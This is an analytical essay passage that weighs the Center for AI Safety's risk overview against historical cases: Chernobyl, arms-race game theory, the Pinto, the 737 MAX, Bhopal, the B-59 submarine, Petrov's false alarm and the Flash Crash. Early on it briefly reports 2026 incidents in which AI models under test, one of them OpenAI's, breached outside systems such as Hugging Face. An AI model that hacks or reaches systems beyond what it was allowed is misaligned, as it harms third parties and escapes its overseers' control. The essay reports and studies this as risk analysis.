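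The response to Chernobyl itself was mixed. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents quickly and one on helping affected countries. They didn't adopt a treaty on plant safety until 1994, and it contained no penalties. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, but many stayed in service, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

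The breaches of 2026 are a small test of the argument, since OpenAI calls its own case a "warning shot". The companies reacted first. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI had shut down the research model by 25 July and also paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. These decisions were costly, but they were voluntary and reversible.

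In September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to make sure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording closely matches the summer's breaches. But the accord is voluntary, unlike the limited but binding treaties that governments adopted in response to Chernobyl, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

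Congress reacted with questions and bills. In September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that senators had demanded information from the company. A November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists proposals ranging from compulsory audits to a ban on releasing superintelligent AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new group of more than two dozen House members from both parties who plan to investigate AI failures and help write laws. Congress had never paid this much attention to AI safety, but the main bills were still proposals at the start of December.

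It is also hard to tell how much of the activity the breaches caused. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a leading bill on audits and incident reporting, grew out of a June draft that predated the attack on Hugging Face. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher did the most to prompt a bipartisan Senate bill. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question did not separate fear of AI from anger about data centers. There was also organized resistance. Reuters found that a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain" AI was spending millions on at least 48 congressional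 races.

None of this refutes the executive's prediction, because nobody died and Chernobyl was a far greater shock. But it does show that a warning can lead to a bill that wouldn't cover a similar incident. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to slow down or stop. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

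## Arms races and commercial races

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that states and companies could not agree to stop racing. They support this by comparing AI with the nuclear arms race and with three commercial disasters: the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal.

### What counts as an arms race

Scholars of international relations usually define an arms race as a competitive military build-up in which each side arms in response to the other, though in everyday speech the term covers almost any rivalry over technology. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace added numerical thresholds, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. Wallace looked for states of roughly equal strength whose military spending grew abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for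 domestic reasons. In an arms race, defence budgets grew by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, and sometimes by as much as 25 percent, compared with a normal rate of 4 or 5 percent. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but unusually rapid growth is a common test.

In an innovation race, such as one between companies trying to patent the same drug, most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a company that is slightly behind has a reason to gamble. In a race to market, several companies can end up selling similar products, but each expects to win more customers by launching earlier. Countries or companies can also be rivals for decades without speeding up in response to each other.

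Scharre concludes that there is no AI arms race by Wallace's test. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Even if the Pentagon had doubled that spending within a year, the whole budget would have grown by only about 0.7 percent. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 percent. Most investment in AI is private. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the leading companies want profit and measure their success by revenue and market share. According to Hatz, many scholars therefore prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that an arms race could develop in military uses of AI.

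### What the nuclear comparison needs

Hendrycks and colleagues write that neither superpower wanted the danger of the Cold War, but each kept building weapons because it saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival. They call this a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party are disastrous for the group, and compare it to climate change. They expect armed forces to automate for the same reason, which would put everyone in more danger without giving anyone much of an advantage.

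Scharre agrees with much of this, but calls it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe. Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

Arming isn't always a mistake, however. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that making a rival less secure can sometimes deter it from attacking, and that building weapons can be the best choice even if the rival responds. Showing that an AI race is a trap requires showing that both countries end up worse off than if both had held back, not just that they are competing.

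### Two games with different solutions

Game theorists would describe the situation with a table. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

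A gets more by racing than by restraining, whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare:

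| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each state now prefers joint restraint to racing alone. States might have this preference if the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI. Each state then does best by matching the other's choice. If A believes that B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3p from restraint and 2 + p from racing, so A should restrain whenever p is above one half.

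In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. Governments might let foreign inspectors watch safety tests, or announce which uses of AI they will avoid, and each would have a reason to keep its word once it believed the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it fully trusted its rival, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a treaty with inspections and penalties. A penalty of 1.5 points for racing alone would turn the first table into a stag hunt, because the payoff for racing alone would fall from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 from joint restraint. States that expect to meet again can also punish racing later, but the prospect of punishment doesn't help much if one side expects to win permanent dominance or if the race might kill everyone.

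Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which game they mean. They write that "Individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. But in their story about automated warfare, the military leaders would prefer less automation on all sides and don't trust their adversaries to hold back. If distrust is what stops them from automating less, they are in a stag hunt.

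More realistic models complicate the advice. In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, teams that knew more about one another's progress took greater risks, so openness about capabilities could increase the danger. Hatz describes another model, by Stafford and co-authors, that combines a nuclear security dilemma with a patent race. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner.

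### Ten percent against 99 percent

In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders estimate that making their weapons more autonomous carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The researchers say that rational leaders may prefer the 10 percent chance of extinction. Whether they should depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction, which the researchers leave open.

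Call the loss from defeat D and the loss from extinction E, and count victory as no loss. Refraining costs 0.99D on average. Automating costs 0.10E, plus something for the possibility that the AI stays under control but the country loses the war anyway. If the chance of that defeat is q, the leaders should automate when

0.10E + 0.90qD < 0.99D

or, rearranged,

D ÷ E > 0.10 ÷ (0.99 − 0.90q)

| Chance of losing the war after automating (q) | How bad defeat must be, as a share of extinction |
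|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99% | 101% |

The example seems to assume the top row, where automating guarantees victory. But in an arms race the enemy automates too, so an even chance of losing is a more natural assumption. Defeat must then be about 19 percent as bad as extinction.

If leaders value every human life equally and judge outcomes by deaths, a 19 percent risk of extinction is equivalent to about 1.5 billion deaths, roughly twenty times the toll of the Second World War and far more than any defeat in history has caused. They might still automate if they expected the victor to impose a permanent tyranny. A leader who cares only about a country of 340 million people would need to expect defeat to kill about 63 million of them to justify automating. A dictator who expects the victors to execute him may consider defeat just as bad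 as extinction, and would then automate in every row of the table except the last. Automating is therefore rational mainly for leaders who give little weight to people outside their own country or to future generations.

The example also treats war as certain. Suppose the chance of war is only 10 percent, but automating carries its 10 percent risk of extinction whether or not war comes. Even if automating guaranteed victory, defeat would have to be slightly worse than extinction to justify automating. The argument is therefore much stronger for states on the brink of war than for states that are merely competing. A general might reply that weakness invites attack, so refraining would make war more likely.

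The same figures show which game the leaders are in. Assume again that war is certain and that the two sides are evenly matched unless only one automates, in which case the other loses 99 percent of the time. Each side that automates adds its own 10 percent risk of extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and defeat as 50, A's average losses are:

| | B refrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
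| A refrains | 25 | 55 |
| A automates | 10 | 39 |

Automating reduces A's loss in both columns, so both sides automate. Each then expects to lose 39, instead of 25 if both refrained, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of extinction when both automate is 19 percent. If defeat counts as a loss of only 10, refraining is better in both columns and there is no race. The game is a stag hunt only if defeat counts as a loss of about 18.5 to 20.4.

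On these assumptions, reassurance alone would rarely stop a race. But if joint restraint also halved the chance of war, the upper end of the range would rise to about 41. Leaders with quite different views of defeat could then hold back if they trusted each other.

### Races against imaginary opponents

In both games, each state knows roughly how strong its rival is. The United States has sometimes been badly wrong about this. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might attack first. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, compared with about forty American ones.

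Their other example is the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American effort because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The Soviet Union then became the second nuclear power sooner because its spies stole secrets from the American programme.

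If the danger in a supposed race comes from misjudging the rival, better intelligence may help a government more than a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Cold War as two sides seeking parity and deterrence, but don't mention that the United States had a tenfold lead in these missiles when it thought it was behind.

Belfield and Ruhl chose two races that began from mistaken fears, so their examples can't show how often such fears are wrong. They accept that some sprints for military technology are justified, and that the scientists of 1942 were right to begin, given how little they knew. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. The United States had offered no proof that it had stopped, and Ken Alibek, the former Soviet official who described the missing filter at Sverdlovsk,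 later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American announcement.

AI may be even harder to check than missiles, because software is less visible. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance and provoke others into spending heavily to match it. Their 2022 reassurance about China, based on American dominance in chips, influential research and talent, has held up less well. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a comparable model four months later.

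### Whether talk of a race can start one

Warning about a race could also make one more likely. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Rivalry already existed by 2018, when research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

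Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race a self-fulfilling belief. Each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which invests more and so confirms the original fear. They also think the race metaphor misleads people about the prize, because there is no finish line after which the loser has to stop.

Talk can have this effect in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent will hold back, but it will race if speeches about a race lower that estimate to 40 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will race at either estimate.

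Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Many of these companies oppose regulation, so they have an obvious motive. This is good evidence that companies spread the narrative, but weaker evidence that they caused the rivalry, since the American and Chinese governments had other reasons to distrust each other.

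The narrative can also change what people accept as safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies use a supposed arms race to justify weaker safety limits than engineers adopted during the actual nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people. A 10 percent chance of extinction in one year would be a thousand times that limit. The comparison is imperfect because Starr's limit was for power stations, not weapons, but it shows how much risk the leaders in the 10-against-99 example are accepting.

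### Evidence that the pressure is real

Governments now use the language of racing openly. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made dominance the main goal. Arbel and Tokson also quote Vice President JD Vance, who feared that an American pause would leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and senators from both parties who warned against falling behind China. Early in 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This closely resembles the choice that Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined three years earlier, although Hegseth gave no probabilities.

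Companies have made similar statements. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". In March OpenAI urged the government to ensure that American AI prevailed over Chinese AI. A month later it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

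A company that asks for lighter regulation gains by exaggerating the foreign threat, so its lobbying is weak evidence of how it would behave without that threat. OpenAI's framework is better evidence, because the company wrote into its own rules that a rival's conduct could affect its precautions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard for this reason.

Scharre, who rejects the term "arms race", uses the V-22 Osprey as an example of rushed military testing. The tilt-rotor aircraft crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Because of schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. As with NASA's flight targets, the pressure did not come directly from a rival, so a country could still test too little even if it won its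 race or called it off.

Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI is worth less than governments think, because rivals learn so quickly. Companies publish research, hire one another's staff and train models on the outputs of other models, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a lead lasts only a few months, cutting safety tests to gain one seems foolish. But the same spread of knowledge keeps competitors close together, which is particularly dangerous in Stafford's model.

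### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues recommended cooperation as the way out of an AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Alexandr Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes relying partly on rivalry. Its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or deterrence by the threat of sabotage. A worried state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with the training of its models, then openly attack its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. The paper argues that major powers are already more or less in this position and proposes ways to make it stable, such as making clear how states would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

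The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state that races can expect to lose a data centre, a much smaller punishment than being destroyed in nuclear retaliation. A government that thought its rivals had a 90 percent chance of stopping it might still try, if it believed success would bring lasting dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that rivals could sabotage the next attempt as well, and that bombing a data centre could lead to a war that nobody wants.

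An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence no longer holds if the first state to build human-level AI gains an overwhelming advantage. Each side then has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is dangerous but fear the other side's success more.

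That criticism assumes that winning the race would bring an enormous advantage. A different Lowy Institute article casts doubt on this, arguing that Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones and would probably follow them to superintelligence, just as other states followed the United States in building nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear weapons systems are not connected to networks, so even a very capable AI might not be able to disable them. If they are right, a country that came second in AI could still rely on nuclear deterrence, and its leaders would have less reason to race or to sabotage rivals.

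They also warn that a state might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, if it believed its rival was about to build an unstoppable weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the fear of such attacks to discourage racing. It might, but only if every government correctly judges how close its rivals are to such a weapon, and the missile gap shows that governments can get this wrong.

### The Ford Pinto

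Companies differ from states in that a government can set rules for all of them. Scharre notes that financial regulators introduced automatic halts after automated trading caused sudden crashes, whereas no authority can impose such a halt on rival armies. The commercial cases in the CAIS overview therefore provide little evidence about how to stop an arms race, though they may still show that competition makes products less safe.

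Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the familiar account of the Ford Pinto, in which Ford was losing customers to imported cars, rushed out the small car in 25 months, and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. They write that a jury found Ford liable for the resulting deaths and injuries. The best-known verdict, in California in 1978, concerned a single crash that killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three other deaths.

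The law professor Gary Schwartz reexamined the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Journalists had written of 500 or more deaths, but federal regulators knew of 27 from fires after rear collisions. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars of its time, though it seems to have done worse in rear-end fires. Schwartz also corrected the story's most notorious detail, a Ford memo that valued a life at $200,000. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers of all kinds of vehicles, and Ford had prepared it for regulators, not to decide where to put the Pinto's tank. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the memo out. Schwartz did not clear Ford completely, because he accepted that it had turned down inexpensive improvements to the car.

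The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann questioned the explanation itself in "Pinto 'Madness' as a Flawed Landmark Narrative" (1999). They found no point at which executives knowingly accepted the danger of fire to compete with imports. Engineers in separate departments saw fuel leak in crash tests, but they judged the results by the standards of an industry in which small cars commonly leaked and no federal rule covered rear collisions. Their account is closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance than to a reckless race.

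Competition still explains why Ford wanted a light, cheap car. It doesn't explain why the Pinto in particular became infamous, because other manufacturers were under the same pressure and built cars with similar death rates. A better argument for Hendrycks and colleagues would be that perhaps no company wanted to pay for safer fuel tanks unless its competitors had to pay too. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the federal government changed the payoffs by requiring every new car to pass a rear-impact test, starting with the 1977 model year.

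### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition played a much clearer role in the 737 MAX crashes. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes, and within weeks Boeing decided to fit new engines to the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

The larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the new plane without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS, and two planes crashed.

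After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published a final report in September 2020 that listed production pressure first among five themes and traced it to competition with Airbus. The other themes were faulty technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work on the regulator's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the regulator. Indonesian accident investigators had listed nine contributing factors for the first crash, including the dependence on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and poor maintenance, but not competition. The two accounts are compatible because the investigators were explaining how the plane crashed, while the committee staff were explaining why Boeing had built it that way. Scharre is more cautious than Hendrycks or the committee staff, and writes only that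 rushing to beat competitors "may have played a role" in accidents with airline autopilots.

Airbus was in the same race, and its new A320 had no comparable crashes. So competition alone did not cause the 737 MAX crashes. An old design, a promise about training and a regulator that relied heavily on the manufacturer also contributed. The training promise may be the most relevant factor for AI, because it gave Boeing a reason to present a significant change as a minor one. An AI company would have a similar incentive if minor updates could skip safety tests that new models had to pass.

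### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster did not involve an arms race or a commercial race. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides there, but demand was weak and smaller producers sold cheaper products, so the plant ran far below capacity and lost money. The management scholar Paul Shrivastava described this decline in *Bhopal: Anatomy of a Crisis* (1987). Managers halved the crews in the unit that handled methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and switched off the refrigeration meant to keep it cool.

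On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank and started a violent reaction. A flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service, and other defences were inadequate. Union Carbide later blamed a disgruntled worker for deliberately adding the water. Indian government scientists blamed the plant's design and operation, including the decision to store so much of the chemical. Even if sabotage happened, it would not explain why so much of the safety equipment wasn't working.

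Hendrycks and colleagues write that people often attribute the neglect to competitive pressure, which is true in that cheaper rivals had taken some of the plant's customers. But the plant was dangerous partly because it no longer mattered much to its owners, and it would have mattered even less in a slower market. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that has fallen behind, or agreed to slow down, and saves money by cutting the staff who monitor the models it still runs.

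## Near misses and automated escalation

The CAIS overview relies on two near misses as well as on disasters such as the leak at Bhopal. In 1962 a Soviet submarine near Cuba did not fire its nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile alarm. Unlike the leak at Bhopal, which killed people, a near miss is persuasive only if the reader accepts a claim about what would have happened if some detail had been different.

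### How a near miss counts as evidence

Near collisions between planes are far more common than crashes, so aviation authorities collect reports of them. If about one in a thousand near collisions ends in a crash, a rise in their number is a warning long before anyone dies. But the authorities know that fraction only because some planes crash. No near miss has turned into a nuclear war, so historians have to use the details of each case to judge how close it came.

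A near miss, such as a driver braking just in time, can also be read as evidence either of danger or of safeguards that work. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the first reading, and write that luck rather than wisdom has saved humanity from nuclear annihilation.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine B-59 surface. According to the CAIS overview, launching the submarine's nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it. Their consent would have led to a launch on any other Soviet submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

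The best-known witness is Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 60°C and men fainting one after another. After an unusually strong blast, Captain Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or waiting for orders, and he doesn't say that the political officer agreed to fire.

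Arkhipov spoke publicly about B-59 only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997, and he put the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said an American plane flew just above the conning tower, blinded the officers with searchlights and fired its cannon past them. The captain, he said, could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or beside them. He claimed no credit for preventing a launch. But he resented the newspaper story that had revealed the incident, so his silence about the torpedo isn't strong evidence against Orlov.

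Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a third version in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. In this version, Savitsky thought the plane was attacking and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. But Ketov wasn't aboard, and Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of the torpedo launchers, remembered it differently. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, quotes Leonenko passing on the command to prepare for firing. Plokhy describes two scares, one underwater and one on the surface.

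The sources don't agree on the rules for firing either:

- In the usual story, as told in National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), all three senior officers had to consent.
- A Russian book that the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* summarizes says that only the Soviet defence minister could authorize a nuclear torpedo.
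- The National Security Archive (2012) reports spoken instructions to the captains to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

The claim that any other submarine would have fired is the easiest to check, because the Americans forced two others to the surface without Arkhipov aboard. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes what reportedly happened on one of them, B-130. Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedo tubes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned him that arming it required permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". This is the closest thing to a test of the claim, and it counts against the overview, though it is imperfect because Shumkov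 doesn't seem to have panicked as Savitsky did.

Arkhipov was also the brigade's chief of staff, not its commander. His position matters a little because in the overview he is a superior officer whose presence changed who could give the order, while in Orlov's version he is one of two colleagues the captain consulted.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might have led captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine published accounts of B-59 and finds many contradictions. He argues that no one person saved the world and that luck doesn't explain the peaceful ending. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), Sergey Radchenko agrees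 with a historian who called the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small". Plokhy's account depends much more on luck. According to The American Scholar, an American captain's courtesy and a Soviet submariner's clumsiness saved the planet if Plokhy is right.

Savitsky probably did order the torpedo readied, since several members of the crew said so. The other captains didn't believe it in 2002, but the commanders had also kept the incident quiet for decades. How close he came to firing is unknown. Orlov himself thought the greater danger was an accident, with exhausted men handling failing machinery, and Burr and Blanton cite a naval historian who agrees. The overview could have used the risk of an accident instead, which is less dramatic than one man's veto but better supported and more relevant to a chapter on technology.

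### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new warning satellites, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

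Hendrycks and colleagues write that a counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on, but they leave out the decisions that people above him would have had to make. His job was to judge the data, and he couldn't launch anything. For a counterstrike to happen, the general staff would have had to believe the warning, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order the strike within minutes, before the radars could confirm that missiles were coming.

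Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a satellite warning alone would have led to a launch, because the Soviet command system looked for confirmation from other sources. Russian diplomats said the same in 2006, though they had an interest in sounding reassuring. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, was much more worried because he thought the whole Soviet system expected an attack that autumn and was ready to retaliate quickly.

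Podvig's argument is stronger on procedure, but leaders under pressure don't always follow procedure. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defences had mistaken a Korean airliner for a spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Still, "likely" is too strong a word for the counterstrike, because without Petrov's decision there would probably have been several more chances to prevent it.

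The overview adds that an AI in Petrov's place could have started a nuclear war. A machine raised the false alarm and a person dismissed it, but two of Petrov's reasons would be easy to program. An AI could be programmed to wait for radar confirmation and to distrust an attack too small to make sense. It would be harder to program the reasons the next officer would need to dismiss a false alarm caused by a fault nobody had foreseen. Developers also couldn't train an AI on real nuclear attacks against a country with early-warning satellites, because there haven't been any.

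B-59 complicates the lesson because the captain may have come close to firing, whereas a machine that followed the reported rule about a holed hull would not have fired, since the hull stayed intact. Petrov was useful because he knew things that the satellite computer did not take into account and had a few minutes to think. An officer with only the machine's recommendation to go on and seconds to approve it would be a much weaker safeguard.

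### Multiplying the counterfactuals

A near miss becomes a war only if several things go wrong in succession. For B-59 to have started a general nuclear war, whatever stopped the captain would have had to be absent, he would have had to fire a nuclear torpedo in the Atlantic, and the attack would have had to escalate. The last step was far from certain. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have replied with nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev believed nuclear war was suicidal, and both he and Kennedy wanted to avoid one.

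The chance of war is the product of the three probabilities. In the overview's version, Arkhipov happened to be on one of four submarines, so there was a 75 percent chance that he would have been on a different one, and a launch would then have been certain. The overview says only that war "may have followed", so the table uses 50 percent for that probability. The other figures are guesses, chosen to show how much the result depends on them. In Petrov's case, the missing safeguard means that the officer on duty reports the attack as real.

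| Reading of the event | Safeguard missing | Weapon then fired | General nuclear war follows | Chance of war | Chance over ten such events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, overview's version | 75% | 100% | 50% | 37.5% | 99% |
| B-59, intermediate | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% | 26% |
| B-59, sceptical | 25% | 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Petrov, overview's version | 50% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| Petrov, intermediate | 50% | 5% | 100% | 2.5% | 22% |
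| Petrov, sceptical | 50% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 300 or more, although everyone would agree on most of what happened. Even the intermediate estimates are alarming, because they imply about a one-in-four chance of nuclear war over ten such crises.

The absence of war is also evidence for the sceptical readings, but weak evidence. The chance of getting through both events without a war was about 44 percent on the overview's versions and 99.8 percent on the sceptical ones, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. After ten escapes like the overview's B-59, the ratio would be about 100 to 1. Adding more narrow escapes to the list therefore makes it less believable that each was as close as the story claims. This argument works only because a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left survivors.

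Hendrycks and colleagues also quote Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of war during the crisis were "between one out of three and even". His figure was an informed impression of the whole crisis, but it can't have included the danger from B-59, because the Americans didn't know then that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Radchenko thinks it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen. The table suggests a milder objection, that anyone can calculate a number but it will mostly reflect the guesses that went into it.

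### Inside the Flash Crash

The overview's third case did happen, and regulators could reconstruct it almost second by second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of fears about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the company had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program therefore used heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded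 more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This reselling raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

A simple model shows how such a loop can get out of hand. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and every contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in total. The program's sales per minute, *S*, then settle where

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + kS), or S = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

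The program sells about 990 contracts a minute if *k* is 1, about 1,640 if *k* is 5, and 9,000 if *k* is 10. Once *k* passes 11.1, sales have no stable level and keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. The same program can therefore run safely for months and then become dangerous when other traders start reselling a little more.

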